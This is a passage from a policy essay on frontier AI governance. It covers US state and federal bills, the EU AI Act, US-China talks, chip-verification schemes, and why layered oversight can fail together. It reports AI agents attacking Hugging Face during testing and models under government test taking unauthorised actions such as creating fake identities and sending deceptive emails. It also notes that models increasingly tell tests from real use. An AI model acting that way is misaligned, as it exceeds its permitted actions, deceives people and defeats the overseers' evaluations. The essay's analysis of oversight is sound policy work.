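| Duties | Publish a framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a framework and other safety information; report incidents; undergo a yearly outside audit |
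| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Penalties and enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation, sought by the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, sought by the attorney general | State officials enforce the law, which obliges companies to follow their own frameworks |

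New York's shorter reporting deadline will probably become the working standard, because a company that must report to New York within three days gains little by waiting 15 days to report to California. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Permanent staff who read every framework and incident report could spot patterns that an attorney general responsible for many other subjects would miss.

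The laws' similarity keeps the cost of compliance down, but they also share weaknesses. None of the three limits how dangerous a model may be or requires approval before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the strictest state proposals failed while moderate ones became law. Passage is a poor measure of whether a law prevents accidents, though a strict bill has to pass before it can protect anyone.

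States can also act together under their general powers. Fifteen of them demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company can ignore a letter from one distant state more easily than a joint demand from fifteen states that could each sue.

### The EU's powers

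The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models than any American state and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

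The duties have applied since August 2025. The Act describes them only briefly, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The Code's safety chapter requires a framework with criteria for deciding when risk is acceptable, and a report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, normally by the time it goes on sale. Companies should usually let independent outsiders evaluate the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

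Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fall under the five-day deadline. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in development, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

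The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, question the company, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which would matter even to a frontier developer. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company risks a fine if it hides a bad test result that the Commission has asked for.

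How far these powers reach outside Europe is uncertain. In the spring of 2026, before they took effect, the Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws and was available only to selected partners. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The two sides announced an agreement on 1 June. The Commission now has a legal right to examine models sold in Europe, but a company could still choose not to sell its most dangerous model there, and the US government could still object to sharing it.

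A regulator's threat to withdraw a model from the market is also less effective when customers depend on the model. A sudden ban would hurt European hospitals and banks whose software relies on it, and they might lobby against the ban harder than the company would. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine a model before its release, although the Act does not require a company to wait for the Commission's decision.

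### Voluntary testing in Washington

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the government has a voluntary 30-day window to access the most cyber-capable models before their release to selected outside partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but PPC Land reports that the White House shelved it after the industry objected. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models qualify.

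On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to the leading AI companies at the White House, but they do not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on reports and people familiar with the meeting. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a source told Nolan that officials had defined neither term clearly. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and the government would hold it in a secure environment and log all access.

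The framework would reportedly also limit the company's internal use of a model during the review. Much of the danger arises in internal use, and most other rules apply to it weakly or not at all. But the limit would apply only to companies that volunteered and only late in development, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This omission is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models and would be unlikely to submit them anyway, but an American company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

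Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a published list of attacks would help criminals, and companies could train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the definitions, the procedure or the list of partners who get early access. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", created behind closed doors. Both criticisms may be right. A company that needs government contracts may feel unable to decline a voluntary review, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat its rivals the same way.

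The review probably helps careful companies, because intelligence agencies know about real attacks that a company's testers have never seen. But this kind of government testing is closer to free outside advice than to regulation, since a careless company can decline it without penalty and a participant may release its model even after a bad result.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced it in the House in July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer set their standards entirely by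 themselves.

The duties increase with the developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over any three-year period would also need a published framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of spending would have to retain a licensed verifier, who could access unredacted records at any time. Counting spending as well as revenue is an improvement on the state laws, because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it earns much revenue.

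The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also closes the gap in SB 53 by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. However, the under secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some developers will no longer be covered, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

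Its boldest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

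In exchange, states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the earlier House draft had proposed to override state laws for three years. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but California could not adopt most of its November proposals. One national standard is reasonable if somebody enforces it, but if a future administration declined to, states would no longer have the power to impose their own rules instead.

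OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory audits. This is its first endorsement of a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The company would bear the cost but would also escape a growing number of state laws. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

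*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two attempts to pass bills quickly also failed. In mid-September John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop, and another senator objected (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). At the end of the month a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety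 bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Warner's bill was separate from the FRONTIER Act, which was in the House. A single objection shows less opposition than a lost vote would, since the other 99 senators might have been in favour.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, which committees can use to obtain documents from companies without any new law. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. The Democrats' victory may also make it harder to trade away state laws, since two of the most important come from Democratic-governed states.

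### Should a regulator be able to block a release?

Mandatory approval bars a company from releasing a model until the government agrees, while an emergency power lets the company release it unless the government objects. The difference matters most when the regulator is unsure or slow, because delay keeps the model off the market under mandatory approval but allows its release under an emergency power.

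The best precedent for requiring approval is thalidomide. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries where it was on sale. Kelsey could withhold approval without proving the drug dangerous, because the company had to show that it was safe and had not done so.

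This burden of proof is attractive for frontier AI because most victims of a disaster would never have agreed to the risk, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Requiring approval would also solve the problem of competitive pressure, which no company can solve alone. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly because rivals would carry on. Holding every developer to the same standard would remove that excuse, at least within one country, and executives who privately wanted more time could take it without falling behind.

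Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill unveiled after the Hugging Face attack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

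The first argument against requiring approval is that regulators may have no reliable way to measure a model's risks. Drug reviewers can rely on clinical trials, whose methods took decades to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, points out that the plan's severe-risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. Without a reliable test, a regulator would have to guess, and could block harmless models or approve a dangerous one and give everyone false confidence.

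Speed is another difficulty. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while major AI models appear every few months and change between releases. Delay can also do harm. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and during a review hospitals would have to wait for it while criminals used whatever was already available.

Government expertise is also scarce. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the Treasury got a leading role in the June order because it is one of the few federal departments whose cybersecurity staff survived recent cuts. A regulator short of experts tends to rely on the company it oversees. American aviation officials let Boeing do much of the certification of its 737 MAX and failed to understand how one of its flight-control systems worked. Two of the aircraft then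 crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Even expert government testers can lose control of a frontier model. Nolan reports that two models the UK's AI Security Institute was testing in July took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It published what happened and is building better controls, which is more than some companies have done. However, mandatory testing would put more dangerous models into government hands.

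A government might also misuse a power to block model releases. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court blocked the designation because it was retaliation that violated the company's right to free speech. Officials with a vague power to refuse approval could have punished Anthropic more quietly, by finding that its next model needed further study.

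These are strong objections to requiring a licence for every frontier model, but they do not justify leaving the government with no way to stop one. Poor tests and scarce staff are reasons to review fewer models and hire more people. The risk of retaliation is a reason to require written findings, short time limits and an appeal to a court, all of which the FRONTIER Act includes.

A sensible next step would be a short compulsory review, perhaps 30 days, for models that reach a dangerous level of capability in the company's or the government's tests. The company could then sell the model unless the regulator gave specific reasons to hold it. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under a similar rule. In 1960, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA found fault with the application, and Congress did not require positive approval until 1962. A regulator with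 a deadline can still be useful if someone competent reads the file and has the power to declare it incomplete.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use, but they would probably have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. The bill gives a verifier 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophe, and by California's account the attack was over in about 60 hours. Only the company's own controls could have stopped the agents in time, though a regulator could have prevented the company from resuming its experiments.

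## What international cooperation adds

A national regulator has authority only within its own country, but a model can affect people elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so over the internet, and they could have reached a hospital network in Nairobi just as easily. Kenya's government would have had no say in how OpenAI contains its tests.

A strict country may also lose developers to a lax one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls the lax country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The EU's AI Act reduces the benefit of moving, because it covers any model sold in Europe, wherever the company trained it. But a rule about sales does not cover a model that a company trains and uses privately in another country. A country can also weaken its rules for fear of losing developers, even before any have moved.

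Governments can cooperate in four ways: by agreeing on what the evidence shows, agreeing on how to test models, accepting one another's audits, and verifying that nobody exceeds agreed limits on development. Cooperation has gone furthest where it demands the least of governments. Endorsing a scientific report requires almost nothing of a government, whereas verified limits would require it to let foreigners inspect its data centres. Of the three measures that Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* proposed in August 2023, only a UN scientific panel exists three years later. The other two were a board to handle crises caused by AI and a regime in which the United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor advanced chips and data centres.

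### Shared science

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support.

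The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often tell a test from real use. A regulator in a small country can rely on that finding without hiring its own experts. The United States supported the report's first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, its second, which China supported.

The UN General Assembly created a newer panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. The assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report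 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

Neither group of scientists can demand information from a company, so both rely largely on published research and voluntary disclosure. They are also slow, and OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra within weeks, so a yearly report would not have helped. Shared science is better suited to longer-term questions, such as whether any test can detect an ability that a model hides.

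China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai in July 2026. Its purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI. If the United States keeps its distance from the UN's scientists while China organises separately, governments could end up with competing accounts of the same evidence.

### Testing one model in several countries

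Suppose government institutes in two countries test the invented company's model with the same 200 biosecurity requests. One institute allows the model one try at each request and gets nine usable answers. The other allows ten tries and gets 40. Both tested the model honestly, but a minister who saw only the totals would think they had tested different models.

National testing institutes formed a network partly to deal with this problem. Belfield lists the governments that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not among the founders. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting that November.

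Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first joint exercise in 2024, on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model. Later exercises covered more languages and, in July 2025, AI agents. The testers learned more about testing than about the models, because seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. In February 2026 the network published its members' agreed practices for automated evaluation. These practices are modest, but a regulator cannot sensibly rely on a foreign test without something like them.

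The United States still takes part in the network through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The network has also dropped the word and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US government has kept working with other governments on measurement while refusing to endorse their joint assessments of risk.

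The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so each institute depends on its own country's law or on the company's consent. Joint tests of a model that is about to launch would be more useful than tests of one that anyone can download, but the institutes would have to share secrets about an unreleased product. Belfield expects them to want to share information such as a company's planned training date and examples of dangerous answers, and says they would need secure systems to do so.

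### Accepting another country's audit

Mutual recognition means a regulator accepts an audit conducted under another country's rules. It would save companies from answering the same questions in a dozen formats and scarce auditors from repeating work. It could also reduce the need to send a dangerous model abroad. In the dispute over Mythos, the European Commission might have accepted detailed American test results instead of seeking its own access, if it had trusted the tests.

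Regulators would have to agree on what an audit is before they could recognize each other's. The Illinois audit covers compliance, while the EU's rules also require evaluation of the model itself, so a company could pass the Illinois audit without producing the evidence the EU requires. Recognition could also encourage companies to choose the country with the most lenient auditors, much as factories in Gujarat chose lenient audit firms.

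Aviation regulators have recognised one another's work for decades. Authorities around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, so a mistake by the US regulator put passengers at risk in Indonesia and Ethiopia. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European officials carried out their own review before letting it fly again. AI regulators should likewise be able to use foreign audits as evidence but keep the right to conduct their own reviews.

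The World Internet Conference recommends exchanging methods and running joint evaluations before exploring recognition of results. That order makes sense because a regulator that has run a test alongside a foreign institute knows how much to trust the institute's next test.

### How prepared are 24 countries?

The same report contains the broadest recent comparison of countries. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The table shows how often countries reached the top two tiers, which the researchers take to mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

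| Area | Share of placements in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator, with countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation: 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems: 6 of 24 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses: 6 of 24 |
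| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment: 5 of 24 |
| Accountability, including open models and supply chains | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 of 24 |

Fourteen of the 24 countries reach the top tiers for taking part in international bodies and shared standards, but only seven do so for warning one another and holding joint exercises. Attending a conference is much easier than agreeing on who will respond to a warning. Fewer than 30% of the countries reach the top tiers on an indicator that combines mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

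The 13 high-income countries are, on the whole, better prepared than the other 11. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, are about as prepared as Egypt, Ethiopia and India, the three poorest in the sample. The researchers gave no country an overall score, so the comparison does not show whether the United States or China governs AI better.

It has other limits too. The writing group is mainly Chinese, although a Cambridge researcher helped lead the project. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence by 31 August 2026, which counts against governments that publish little. The questions don't cover military AI and only partly cover frontier models. For example, a privacy authority's decision about a chatbot can count as regulatory action on AI, even though it has nothing to do with weapons or models escaping control. State laws can count towards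 a country's result, so California's laws may improve the American result.

### Four institutions for verified limits

Belfield offers one of the more detailed plans for going beyond shared tests. He proposes four institutions, each of which relies on others for information or enforcement. He assumes that training frontier models will keep requiring enormous numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track.

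| Institution | What it would inspect | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Plans for large training runs, security, data centre use and test results | Company records and independent assessors |
| International AI agency | Whether companies and data centres meet shared standards | Similar national rules, findings from testing institutes and governments' consent |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Where advanced chips are, who owns them and whether anyone has tampered with them | Reports from chip suppliers, and the agency's judgement of which countries comply |
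| Joint project of the US and its allies | Its own training runs and the organisations licensed to use its models | A reliable supply of chips, and the agency to oversee transfers of models |

Domestic regulation comes first. A company would give the government a risk assessment before a large training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run. To look for undeclared runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip didn't return a solution in time, it might be in use for a secret run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Governments could bar companies that rejected these checks from buying large quantities of chips.

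The international agency would set common standards and check that countries applied them. It would begin by comparing companies' conduct with their published promises and later add remote monitoring. Eventually, it might send inspectors to the largest data centres. They could protect trade secrets by checking only randomly chosen racks for tampering. The agency would also help poorer countries benefit from AI, which would give them a reason to join. A rival proposal would have an international body certify countries instead of companies and data centres. This would be less intrusive, but it could miss a secret data centre in a country with excellent laws.

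The Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries that failed the agency's checks by barring them from importing large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips could be roughly located by how long they took to respond to a signal, or could slow down unless they regularly received a new digital permit. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

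In the joint project, the United States and its allies would share the cost of training frontier models, with private companies as partners. Belfield ranks the joint project above company-led and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The project would remove some of the separation that layered oversight depends on. The American government would probably make the main decisions in a project that it was also supposed to regulate, and perhaps four competing frontier projects would become one. Belfield acknowledges this concentration of power and wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

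### Is a data centre like a uranium plant?

The nuclear comparison works best for the inputs to AI. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both expensive and hard to make, and the plants that use them are hard to hide. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each export-controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The comparison also answers the objection that nobody can inspect software, since inspectors would examine the machines that produce it.

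The comparison with uranium works much less well for the output, a trained model. A thief can copy a model in hours and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, or across many small sites, inspectors could watch every large data centre and still miss one of these models. Belfield accepts that either development would weaken his case.

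The IAEA also does a narrower job than the comparison implies. Its compulsory inspections mostly account for nuclear material, to make sure nobody diverts it to weapons. Its reactor safety standards are largely advisory, and its safety reviewers visit at a country's invitation, as they did in Japan before Fukushima. An AI agency that judged whether a company's models were safe would be attempting something the IAEA has little power to do, and it would have no unit of measurement as clear as the kilograms used to account for nuclear material.

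The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats the leading powers differently. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, which accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. A similar bargain for AI would exempt the countries that produce most frontier models from mandatory inspection. Belfield mentions the complaint that such a divide is unfair to other countries, but the greater danger is to safety, because inspections would be required only where few frontier models are developed.

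History also suggests that intrusive inspection comes late. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for years, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means that needed no cooperation. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have more reason for the same fear, since their most valuable product fits on a set of hard drives.

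Chip exports give the United States less leverage than when Belfield wrote. He expected American export controls to last because both parties supported them, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Huawei also makes its own AI chips. The United States cannot easily use chips to enforce a safety agreement if it allows their sale for revenue and the buyer has another supplier.

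### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is useful in Washington because it does not depend on trusting Beijing.

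The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade setting involves senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the work on safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and lists mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

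After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another session in November. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) describes this as one of several small steps from a summit without major breakthroughs. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The leaders' views differ more than the statements do. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

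Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). As of 17 November, the next session had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

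Those details matter because a channel is useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who already know each other are more likely to believe that an attack by an escaped model was an accident.

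The channel also depends on each government knowing what has happened inside its own companies. California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so if a similar attack had hit a Chinese bank, an American official might have learned of it from Beijing. Better domestic incident reporting would improve the channel more than another summit would.

### Should other steps wait for China?

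The case for an early agreement applies Anthropic's argument against a company pausing alone to the United States. China is the other leading developer of frontier models, and its companies publish the strongest open-weight ones, so a deal without China would leave much of the risk uncovered. An agreement may also become harder to reach as each country's armed forces come to depend on AI.

Belfield shares the concern that safeguards others ignore could hold democratic countries back. He nevertheless expects an agency of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan for the joint project. However, China might see an allied chip agreement as one more attempt to contain it. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips,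 but this helps only if Beijing believes the offer.

The two views conflict less if we consider how much each measure would slow developers down. Outside audits, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers take little of a developer's time, and better security against theft helps a country keep its lead, so governments have no good reason to delay any of these until China does the same. But a rival could use a long halt to training to catch up, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting a halt without a way to check that the other is complying.

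Domestic rules also have to come first because a government that cannot count the large training runs in its own territory cannot credibly promise another government to limit them. But Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did, while frontier models change every few months. If the most serious dangers arrive within a few years, a plan that leaves China until last will finish too late. American and Chinese experts could start now on work that requires little trust, such as jointly testing whether a data centre can prove, without revealing what it is running, that it is not running a large training job.

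## Whether the layers check one another

Every layer of oversight, from a company's own testers to a foreign regulator, will miss some dangerous faults. Several layers together miss far fewer, but only if they tend to miss different ones.

### Four layers and a shared blind spot

Suppose four layers examine a company's models and each misses 30% of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the share of dangerous faults that gets past all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81%, which is about eight in every 1,000.

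Now suppose that one shared cause makes all four layers miss the fault in 10% of cases, perhaps because the company left a set of test runs out of the records they all use. Each layer still misses 30% of faults overall, so assessing the layers one at a time would show no difference. The shared cause accounts for 10 of those 30 percentage points, so in the remaining 90% of cases each layer misses 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 2/9, of the faults. All four layers miss a fault 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)^4 of the time, or about 10.2%, which means that about 102 faults in 1,000 get through instead of eight.

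| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.0% |

With the shared cause, the joint rate can never fall below 10% however many layers the company adds. A fifth layer with the same weakness would catch fewer than two more faults in 1,000, however good it was otherwise. A mediocre fifth layer that used separate evidence, and so avoided the shared cause, would help much more. Even if it missed half of all faults, it would cut the joint rate from 10.2% to 5.1%.

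These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) makes the same calculation for methods of training AI to behave safely. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several methods, though the methods also differ a good deal. Oversight bodies need a similar comparison of the conditions that could make them fail.

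### What could blind every layer

The most serious reason the layers could fail together is that they all rely on evidence the company produces. Its testers record the results, the checking team reads the records, the auditor samples them, and directors get a summary. A regulator may demand the underlying documents, and an international institute sees whatever the regulator or the company passes on. If a test run is missing from the testers' records, it will probably be missing everywhere else.

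A legal power to demand documents only partly solves this. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

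Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that every current approach has this weakness, because company safety teams and outside regulators both depend on the developer's cooperation. He points out that no developer paused when an open letter asked them all to in March 2023. His argument is slightly overstated, since the EU can now evaluate a model itself and fine a company that misleads it, and Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's cooperation. But most of the routine information that overseers receive does depend on the developer's cooperation.

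Similar tests can also make the layers fail together. If the company, its auditor and a government institute all give a model the same kind of task, a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others. The directors could then easily mistake three reassuring results for independent confirmations. A foreign government that accepted those results would make the same mistake.

Such overlaps are likely because there are few experts. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and investigated the Hugging Face attack. It began as a team inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September. None of this suggests misconduct, but a problem METR overlooks could mislead the boards of two companies and several regulators. Governments have few people of their own who could catch it. The EU unit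 that enforces the rules for frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web. Regulators also hire from the same companies and research groups as auditors.

Most of the layers receive money from the company in some form. Engineers and checkers often own shares, and so do many directors. Auditors depend on the company's fees, and a similar arrangement distorted auditors' reports in Gujarat. Officials receive nothing from the company but may hope to work there later.

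Even METR, which took no fee for examining the Hugging Face attack, has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. To its credit, METR also admits, as few auditors would in print, that it worries a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

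Political pressure can weaken several layers at once. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead may tell its regulator to be lenient and may refuse to support an international assessment. The same message reaches directors, who then have less reason to worry about penalties, and auditors who hope for government contracts. Mascellino reports that when Trump announced the accord, he said AI firms should police themselves.

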